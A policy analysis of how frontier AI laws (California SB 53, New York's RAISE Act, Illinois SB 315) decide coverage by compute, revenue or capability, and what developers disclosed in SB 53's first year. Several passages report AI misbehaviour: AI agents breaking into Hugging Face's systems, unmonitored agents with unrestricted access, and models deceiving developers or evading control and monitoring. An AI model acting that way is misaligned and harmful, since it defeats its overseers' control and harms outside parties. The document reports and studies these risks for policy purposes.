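# Public-benefit and transparency mandates for AI labs that do not depend on compute thresholds: scope and limits

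## Compute thresholds and the other ways to decide which AI developers a law covers

Public-benefit and transparency mandates legally require companies that build artificial intelligence to serve a stated public purpose, publish information about their models, or report accidents. Most laws aimed at the most advanced AI impose these duties only on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train, called a compute threshold. Other rules cover developers based on other criteria, such as their revenue, their number of users, their legal form, or simply the fact that they employ people and sell things. Every rule of either kind has a coverage test, which determines the companies or models it applies to, and a duty, which is what a covered company must do. Much of the argument about compute thresholds concerns only the coverage test.

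### What training compute is

Developers train a model by running a large body of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 A100s a year, and more in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed.

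A developer can calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the speed they reached. It can also calculate it from the model's design, since a standard language model needs about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training data. The European Commission accepts both methods, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports some of its worked examples. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training data used 7.5 × 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP). Another model, with 1 billion parameters, trained for 370,000 chip-hours on newer hardware and used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, almost nine times as much, so a model's size is a poor guide to its training compute. Whether to count further training after the main run is disputed, but California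 and the EU both count it.

### Why lawmakers chose it

A compute threshold lets a law impose duties, such as security requirements, while a model is still in training, because developers budget for large training runs before starting them and so know their compute figures in advance. Compute also tracked ability, since researchers had found that models trained with more compute made smaller errors in predicting unseen data, following regular relationships called scaling laws, and models with lower error tended to do better at other tasks. Finally, compute is expensive enough that no university laboratory or young startup would cross a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations by accident. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations would cost roughly $7 million and 10^26 roughly $70 million, counting only chip rental for the final run, at a price they call optimistic.

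Heim and Koessler add that the provider of the chips can check a developer's compute figure without seeing trade secrets, and that a developer who cuts compute to escape the law will get a weaker model if its methods stay the same. But they acknowledge that compute correlates only loosely with prediction error, error with ability, and ability with risk. They conclude that a threshold should work as a first filter that brings a model to a regulator's attention and obliges its developer to test it. The test results, not the compute figure, should then determine which precautions the developer must take.

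### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, introduced the 10^26 threshold. The order required companies training a model above that threshold to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the trained parameters) and the results of their safety tests (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Both thresholds were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce set better technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

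By then the same number had appeared in a California bill, SB 1047 of 2024, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but not the dollar threshold, which would have risen only with inflation. At Heim and Koessler's price, a run of just over 10^26 operations would have cost less than $100 million, so the bill would not have covered the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Exactly a year later he signed a lighter successor, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500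 million in yearly revenue.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25. The law presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, whereas in the American texts the threshold determines whether the law applies at all. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold and may argue at the same time that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* says the Commission must amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary, and as of 27 July 2026 the figure was still 10^25.

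### Why "frontier model" resists definition

All these figures are proxies for identifying a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The term still has no agreed definition. Of the definitions surveyed in *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), some are based on relative ability, some on ability and risk together, and some on training compute.

The set of frontier models also changes quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that Newsom requested around the time of his veto, listed eight noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, listed seven in May 2026, none of which were among the earlier eight.

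Toner and Fist, summarising a series of expert workshops, point out that people use "frontier" to mean either the models at the cutting edge or every model above some level of danger. Under the first definition, a law stops covering a model once better ones appear, even if it is as dangerous as before. Under the second, the law covers more models every year, until most of them are far from the cutting edge. Toner and Fist prefer the first because they think regulation should begin by showing governments what is new and uncertain.

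*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also uses the first sense, defining frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This is a good description but a problematic coverage test, because a developer planning a model cannot know how good its rivals' models will be by the time it finishes. Direct tests of dangerous ability also come late, since they need a model to test. Lawmakers therefore have to rely on proxies, whose connection to what they stand for can weaken over time.

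A compute threshold that nobody updates can miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones at the same time. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of this yearly reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years at the low estimate, or about seven months at the high one. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper, so more developers can afford to cross any fixed threshold. Sexton cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted at least 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025 and projected 239 above 10^26 by 2030.

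Developers now also get better answers by letting a model work longer on each question after training, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing thresholds don't count this computation. It lists three other ways to reach frontier ability while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an existing model. Some of this is ordinary engineering, but a threshold also gives developers a reason to use these methods to stay below it. Toner and Fist compare this to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split their payments.

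These objections are strong against using compute as the only test but much weaker against using it as a first filter, which is all that its more careful defenders propose. *Beyond Training* itself would keep the thresholds as a pre-screen. The important question is then whether a law has another way to cover the models that the filter misses. The EU does, because the Commission has the power to designate models, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

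### Five kinds of coverage test

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible thresholds into four families, based on the developer, the cost of the model, the model's own properties, or its impact. Rules with no size test form a fifth family.

| What the test looks at | Example and status | When a developer can know |
|---|---|---|
| Cost or compute of the model | SB 1047: more than 10^26 operations and $100 million (vetoed, September 2024) | Before training |
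| Measured capability | Executive Order 14409: result on a classified cyber benchmark (signed June 2026, voluntary) | Once there is a model to test |
| Size or spending of the company | SB 53: more than $500 million in revenue, on top of a compute test (in force) | At the end of each financial year |
| Users or observed impact | EU AI Act, Annex XIII: at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU (in force) | After release |
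| Nothing about size | California Labor Code, section 1102.5: protection for employees who report violations of law (in force) | Always |

The capability test in the table comes from President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs federal agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer has to ask to find out whether its model is covered. The order rules out any compulsory licence, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

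The impact test is one of several criteria, including benchmark results, that the Commission can weigh when deciding whether to designate a model. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to start from the law's purpose. For example, a law meant to shelter startups can use headcount or revenue, while one meant to prevent misuse should look at what the model can do. They then judge any test by how early a developer can know the answer, how easily anyone can measure it, and whether an outsider can check it. On the last point, they cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, which led to widespread "null compliance". California's legislature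 included all three criteria in SB 53 for the Department of Technology to consider when it recommends changes to the law's definitions each year, beginning by 1 January 2027.

No family of tests does well on every count. Compute can be measured early but is only loosely related to harm. Capability and impact are closer to what lawmakers care about, but they become known late. Company size is simple to check, but Bommasani and colleagues caution against generic size tests. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer of an influential model, and note that a size test could also cover a giant from another industry that is only trying out AI. Their objection is weaker against a test of AI spending, which would not count such a company's other business.

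### The test and the duty can come apart

A law with a compute threshold can also cover models below it. Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties that follow concern models above that threshold, but the whistleblower chapter defines catastrophic risk by reference to any "foundation model", a general-purpose model of any size (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its protection therefore extends to reports of catastrophic risk from any of the company's foundation models. If a safety employee at a frontier developer has good reason to think that one of its small models, far below the threshold, could help someone make a biological weapon, the company may not punish that employee for telling the state's Attorney General.

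The same employee at a firm that had never trained a model above 10^26 operations would have no such protection under SB 53, even if the model were identical, because even a broad duty applies only to developers that meet the law's coverage test.

### What can work without a compute threshold

The main reason to exempt small developers is to spare them costs they cannot bear, so the case for a threshold is weakest where the duty is cheap. Several duties now under debate are cheap. Disclosure rules often require information that a company already holds for its own use, as Bommasani and colleagues observe. Incident reporting costs a company little until it has an incident. Whistleblower protection mostly forbids practices such as retaliation and gagging clauses, which a small firm can avoid as easily as a large one.

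However, government staff have to read the reports, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that reporting rules in other fields have made useful information hard to find by collecting too much. California's legislature was cautious. In its SB 53 findings, it refers to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it also acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and calls for further legislation.

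Two other kinds of obligation depend on a developer's legal form, not on the size of its models. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that its directors must weigh against shareholders' financial interests. Charity law requires a nonprofit to use its assets for its charitable purpose, which matters here because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. But a developer ordinarily chooses its own legal form, so it can avoid both obligations by organising as a conventional corporation.

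General liability and consumer law already bind every developer. In California, anyone who injures another person by failing to take ordinary care is responsible for the injury. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described this rule as existing law in its analysis of SB 1047. Federal and state consumer statutes also forbid companies to deceive customers, including about safety. SB 53's duties add to those under other law and do not limit existing remedies. Heim and Koessler think tort and criminal law obviously should not depend on compute. The weakness of liability and consumer law is that they mostly work after harm is done. An injured person must find out what happened and show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, often with evidence that only the developer holds, and neither generally requires a developer to publish its safety tests before anyone is hurt.

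## California's SB 53: disclosure duties tied to compute and revenue

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires some AI developers to publish safety information before anyone is hurt, which liability and consumer law generally do not. Whether the act covers a developer depends on compute, and how much a covered developer must do depends on revenue.

### The definitions

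As enacted, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

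A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. Because intended compute counts, coverage begins when a developer starts a training run that it plans to take past the threshold, possibly months before the run gets there. A company also seems to remain a frontier developer after it retires the model, because the definition includes anyone who "has trained" one.

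A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. An investor without control is not an affiliate, but a parent company with high revenue cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its lab in a subsidiary with no sales.

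Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model that contributed to hundreds of deaths one at a time would not meet the definition. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

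### What each tier owes

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework; review it every year |
| Transparency report, when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Website, contact route, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
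| Risk from models in internal use | No duty | Send the state a summary of any assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days; tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Nothing further |
| Truthfulness | No materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | No such statement about compliance with its own framework |
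| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff and no gagging clauses; notice of their rights | An anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported |
| Civil penalty | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The most demanding of these duties is to produce a frontier AI framework, a document describing how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It must address ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The act sets no minimum standard for any of them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, describes the bill as requiring developers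 only to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks.

A company could therefore lawfully publish a weak framework. Once the framework is published, the company must comply with it, and the Attorney General can sue if it does not. This gives legal force to documents that the major developers had already been publishing voluntarily. It also gives developers a reason to promise less, since a company can be fined for skipping a specific test it committed to run before every release, but faces much less risk of a fine if it committed only to "appropriate evaluation". A developer may also change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

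A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for a purpose other than developing or evaluating it. No report is required for a model that a company uses only for its own work. The periodic summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services are meant to cover such models, but they are confidential, and only large frontier developers have to send them.

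SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines them narrowly. Theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer has no duty under the act to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. The same condition applies to loss of control over a model. The act also counts any harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. Deception is the only category that requires no injury. It covers a frontier model that tricks its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. The act exempts individual incident reports from California's public records law, so the public does not see them. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary.

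SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that reporting a danger probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. The court can order the company to pay a winning employee's attorney's fees.

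Those lawsuits matter because the civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers and only the Attorney General can seek it. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report a fatal incident breaks the law, but the act provides no fine for it. Other laws might provide a remedy, since SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place.

### How the bill narrowed

SB 1047, the predecessor that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models based on their compute and training cost, and its duties were much heavier than SB 53's. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have needed safeguards before training began, including the ability to shut the whole system down, and would have had to hire outside auditors. The bill also would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties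 could have reached 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model for a first offence and 30% for later ones.

Newsom's veto message was largely about the coverage test. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also criticised the bill for ignoring where a system was used and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large one.

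SB 53 addresses the second complaint far better than the first. It replaced the strict standards with disclosure but kept the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so a small specialised model falls outside it, as it would have under SB 1047. One defence is that a gap in coverage matters less when the duties are light. But a disclosure law could also give the public false comfort if people assumed that it covered every dangerous model.

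An earlier version of SB 53 partly met the governor's point. It covered foundation models below the compute threshold, set the revenue threshold for large developers at $100 million, and let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the committee's analysis, the sponsors met opponents' concerns by removing the smaller models, raising the revenue threshold to $500 million, and replacing the Attorney General's power with a duty on the Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations. The same round of changes removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protection. It also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm.

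The whistleblower chapter's reference to foundation models of any size looks left over from the wider draft, since the committee uses almost the same definition in its commentary to describe the whole bill.

The loss of the Attorney General's rulemaking power may prove the most important of the three changes to coverage. The committee acknowledged that more efficient training might make the 10^26 figure out of date. The Attorney General could have responded with a new rule, but the Department of Technology can only advise, and any change then needs a bill passed by the legislature and signed by the governor. The department took public comments on the three frontier definitions until 1 June 2026. It may propose tests based on capability instead of compute or revenue, and it must align with any federal definition so far as that fits the act's purposes.

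### Four invented firms

Firm A has $20 billion in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, so it is a large frontier developer and must meet every duty in the table. The maximum penalty for a violation is 0.005% of its yearly revenue. A fine would therefore matter to A mainly because of the publicity, unless the Attorney General could count many violations.

Firm B also has $20 billion in revenue, but its largest model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, so B has no duties under SB 53. It need not publish a framework or report incidents, and only the general whistleblower law protects its safety staff. This holds even if better training methods have made B's model as capable as A's. Later training counts, however, so a little over 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning on the same model would take B past the threshold. SB 53 does not add together the compute used for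 separate models, so B could train ten models of this size, using 8 × 10^26 operations in all, and still fall outside the act.

Firm C is a startup with $40 million in revenue, $1.2 billion in research spending and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. It is a frontier developer but not a large one. When it releases the model, it must publish a transparency report, which could fit on one page and need not mention risk. It must also report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not gag or retaliate against its whistleblowers. It has no duty to assess catastrophic risk, and it can comply with the rule on misleading statements by saying nothing about the subject. If C breaks any of these rules, the act gives a remedy only to its own safety employees, and only for gagging or retaliation.

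C plainly has the resources of a serious frontier laboratory, but the revenue test misses them because investors' money is not revenue. The test also takes effect late. If C's sales took off in 2027 and reached $2 billion by December, the heavier duties would begin only in January 2028. SB 1047 would have applied to C in full. At the price Heim and Koessler estimated, about $70 million for 10^26 operations, C's training run would have cost some $140 million, which passes that bill's $100 million cost test. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, objects that an earlier federal draft relied on revenue alone and so let a lab with ample capital and no sales train frontier models without having any duties. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that has not become law, has no revenue floor for its basic duties.

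Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases the weights for anyone to download. Firm D then fine-tunes that model using 10^22 operations, 1/20,000 of the original run. D's finished model is a frontier model because the count includes both the original run and the fine-tuning. It is much less clear whether D is a frontier developer.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use". On a plain reading, D has no duties, because it has used 10^22 operations and the other company used the rest. But the definition measures that compute against "the technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the rule that the original run counts. That rule covers modifications the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", and it does not require the same developer to have trained that model. On this second reading,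 the whole 2 × 10^26 operations count towards D, which becomes a frontier developer on the day it starts fine-tuning.

The plain reading is better. The alternative would make any student who adapts a large open model a frontier developer, which is hard to reconcile with the legislature's stated wish to avoid burdening smaller companies. But the act also instructs courts to construe it liberally in favour of its purposes. That would give some support to a court that wanted to apply the act to D, perhaps because D had removed the model's safeguards and someone had died.

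If the act does not cover D, it is unclear who must report an incident involving D's version. The original developer must report incidents pertaining to "its frontier models", but the act does not settle whether these include a model that D has altered and runs on its own machines. The original developer also might not learn of the incident.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally resembled SB 1047 much more than SB 53. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined frontier models as those that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost. It also counted a model as a frontier model if it was distilled from one at a compute cost of more than $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a larger model or its output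 to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

This addressed one of the main ways to reach frontier ability with little training compute, but only for developers that spent heavily on compute. The duties fell on "large developers", meaning those that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A startup whose only model was a $6 million distillation would have had no duties under the law. A company that had already spent heavily on frontier models could not have escaped the law by releasing a small distilled version in place of the big one.

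The first version of RAISE also banned deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert.

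The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original text and adopted California's definitions. It dropped the deployment ban and the distillation clause. On the natural reading, a distilled model now counts only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, because training a new model on another's output does not modify the older one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that the switch from compute to revenue narrows the group of developers with the heavier duties. For example, Firm C's $140 million training run would have made it a large developer under the first version, but its $40 million in revenue puts it in the lighter tier under the second. The change also widened the law slightly, because a developer whose run passed 10^26 for less than $100 million would have had no duties before and now has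 the basic ones.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that it is the third state law on the same pattern. All three laws use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, so none of them covers firm B.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
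|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large frontier developers | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
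| Whistleblower rules for safety staff | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's main addition is a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services, which large frontier developers must pay for. They must also file a statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, developers that fail to file face a penalty of $1,000 a day, and the office must publish a list of those that have filed. The list should make it easier to notice a company that has decided, without saying so, that the law does not apply to it. Such companies are hard to identify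 in California. New York also exempts universities' academic research and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) otherwise finds the two laws identical in scope.

New York therefore copied the uncertainty about firm D as well. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul's approval memo touched on part of it, providing that when an unaffiliated third party has modified a frontier model, the original developer's incident report, "if any", may describe the limits of what the developer knows. This suggests that the original developer may sometimes have to report on D's version, but the amended law's section on reporting does not repeat the point. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence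 Safety Measures Act* instead defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for one. This definition omits the phrase about what the person has used or intends to use, which was the basis for the best textual argument that D is exempt.

Illinois requires a yearly third-party audit, and Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reports that no other state does. California dropped a similar requirement, which would have started two years later than Illinois's. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, must see unredacted documents, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Because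 those duties include following the framework, an auditor can catch a company that promised a test and never ran it, but a company that follows a weak framework commits no violation. In Illinois, as in California, only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

### Federal preemption

Congress could override all three laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that preempts it, but Congress has not passed one. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that, in Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, suggests several ways to attack state AI laws, including claims that they interfere with interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state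 AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). A more direct threat came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill was aimed at laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026), which seems to include these three. Proposals since then have been more favourable to the states. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major federal proposals on frontier AI, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. None would override stronger state laws, and none has become law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects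 the differing state laws to outlast November's midterm elections, but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

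## What companies disclosed in the first year of SB 53, and who checked it

In the first eleven months of SB 53, some of the largest developers published a great deal about the safety of their models. These disclosures went well beyond the act's requirements in places, but they also gave critics grounds to allege a breach. Outsiders could check only a little of what was published, mostly on terms the companies set.

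### What became public

California keeps no register of covered developers, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether any company failed to publish a framework it owed. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-documented cases, and they handled the duty differently. The argument over OpenAI concerns its Preparedness Framework, which classifies models by risk and requires special safeguards for some models rated high. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy.

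Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its older policy and contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally. In the exchange that followed, described in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Even if Calvin is right, Anthropic has not violated SB 53, because the act sets no minimum for what a framework must promise. A developer can make modest promises in the framework it writes for the statute and more ambitious ones in a separate policy, where the Attorney General would presumably find them harder to enforce.

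Anthropic has also loosened the ambitious document, its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the new version's basic design principle and writes that adopting it broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

Yet Anthropic also published far more than the summaries of risk assessments that SB 53 requires. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post, the company's August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages and covers the risks of models acting against their developer's intentions, AI automating AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights two unflattering passages, one on training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and another on unmonitored agents that had unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

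The public knows much less about incident reports. Companies file them confidentially with the Office of Emergency Services, whose first yearly summary is not due until 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many reports the office has received unless a company or an official discloses it. The state did comment on one incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. It said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

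### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning OpenAI considered it capable enough to help someone cause serious harm through hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI disputed the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

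The disputed safeguards are meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring them for any model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI says they are required only when that risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It says GPT-5.3-Codex does not have this ability. OpenAI admits that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and explained its reading in the safety report it published with the model to clarify it. Calvin wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him.

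OpenAI's defence depends both on a favourable reading of the text and on the model actually lacking long-range autonomy. OpenAI has said that it has no definitive way to measure that autonomy, and it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The company's position looks weaker here than on the wording. If a safeguard depends on an ability that only the company assesses, using tests it considers imperfect, the company largely decides for itself whether its promise applies. New York's earlier AI rule had the same weakness in its coverage test.

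SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI to change its framework before the release, so the legal question is only whether OpenAI followed the framework it had in place. There was no breach if the framework meant what OpenAI says and the model lacked autonomy. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI broke a promise that it could lawfully have withdrawn. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the act requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and don't violate it.

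OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has apparently announced no outcome since. The act caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove several violations to reach the millions of dollars that Nolan says are possible.

The Midas Project could make its case by comparing OpenAI's published framework with its published safety report. Because of SB 53, it could allege a violation of law rather than only a broken voluntary promise. But public documents could not settle the dispute. That would take someone with authority to interpret the framework and access to OpenAI's test results, and SB 53 gives no outside evaluator that role. The framework's ambiguity also helped OpenAI, as loose wording generally helps companies under the act. Courts must construe the act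 liberally, but they might not extend that rule to a document that a company wrote.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside checking in 2026 came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside frontier companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. SB 53 did not require any of this. It only requires large developers to summarise the part that outside evaluators played in their risk assessments, and developers need not use any.

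METR's October review covered the part of the August report about misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the eight main claims in that part's argument. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they are hiding, and that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm. It also argues that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour, and that the expected harm from such misalignment appearing only in certain circumstances is low. It further claims that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the damage, that it has considered the right dangers, and that nobody is likely to have made a model misaligned on purpose.

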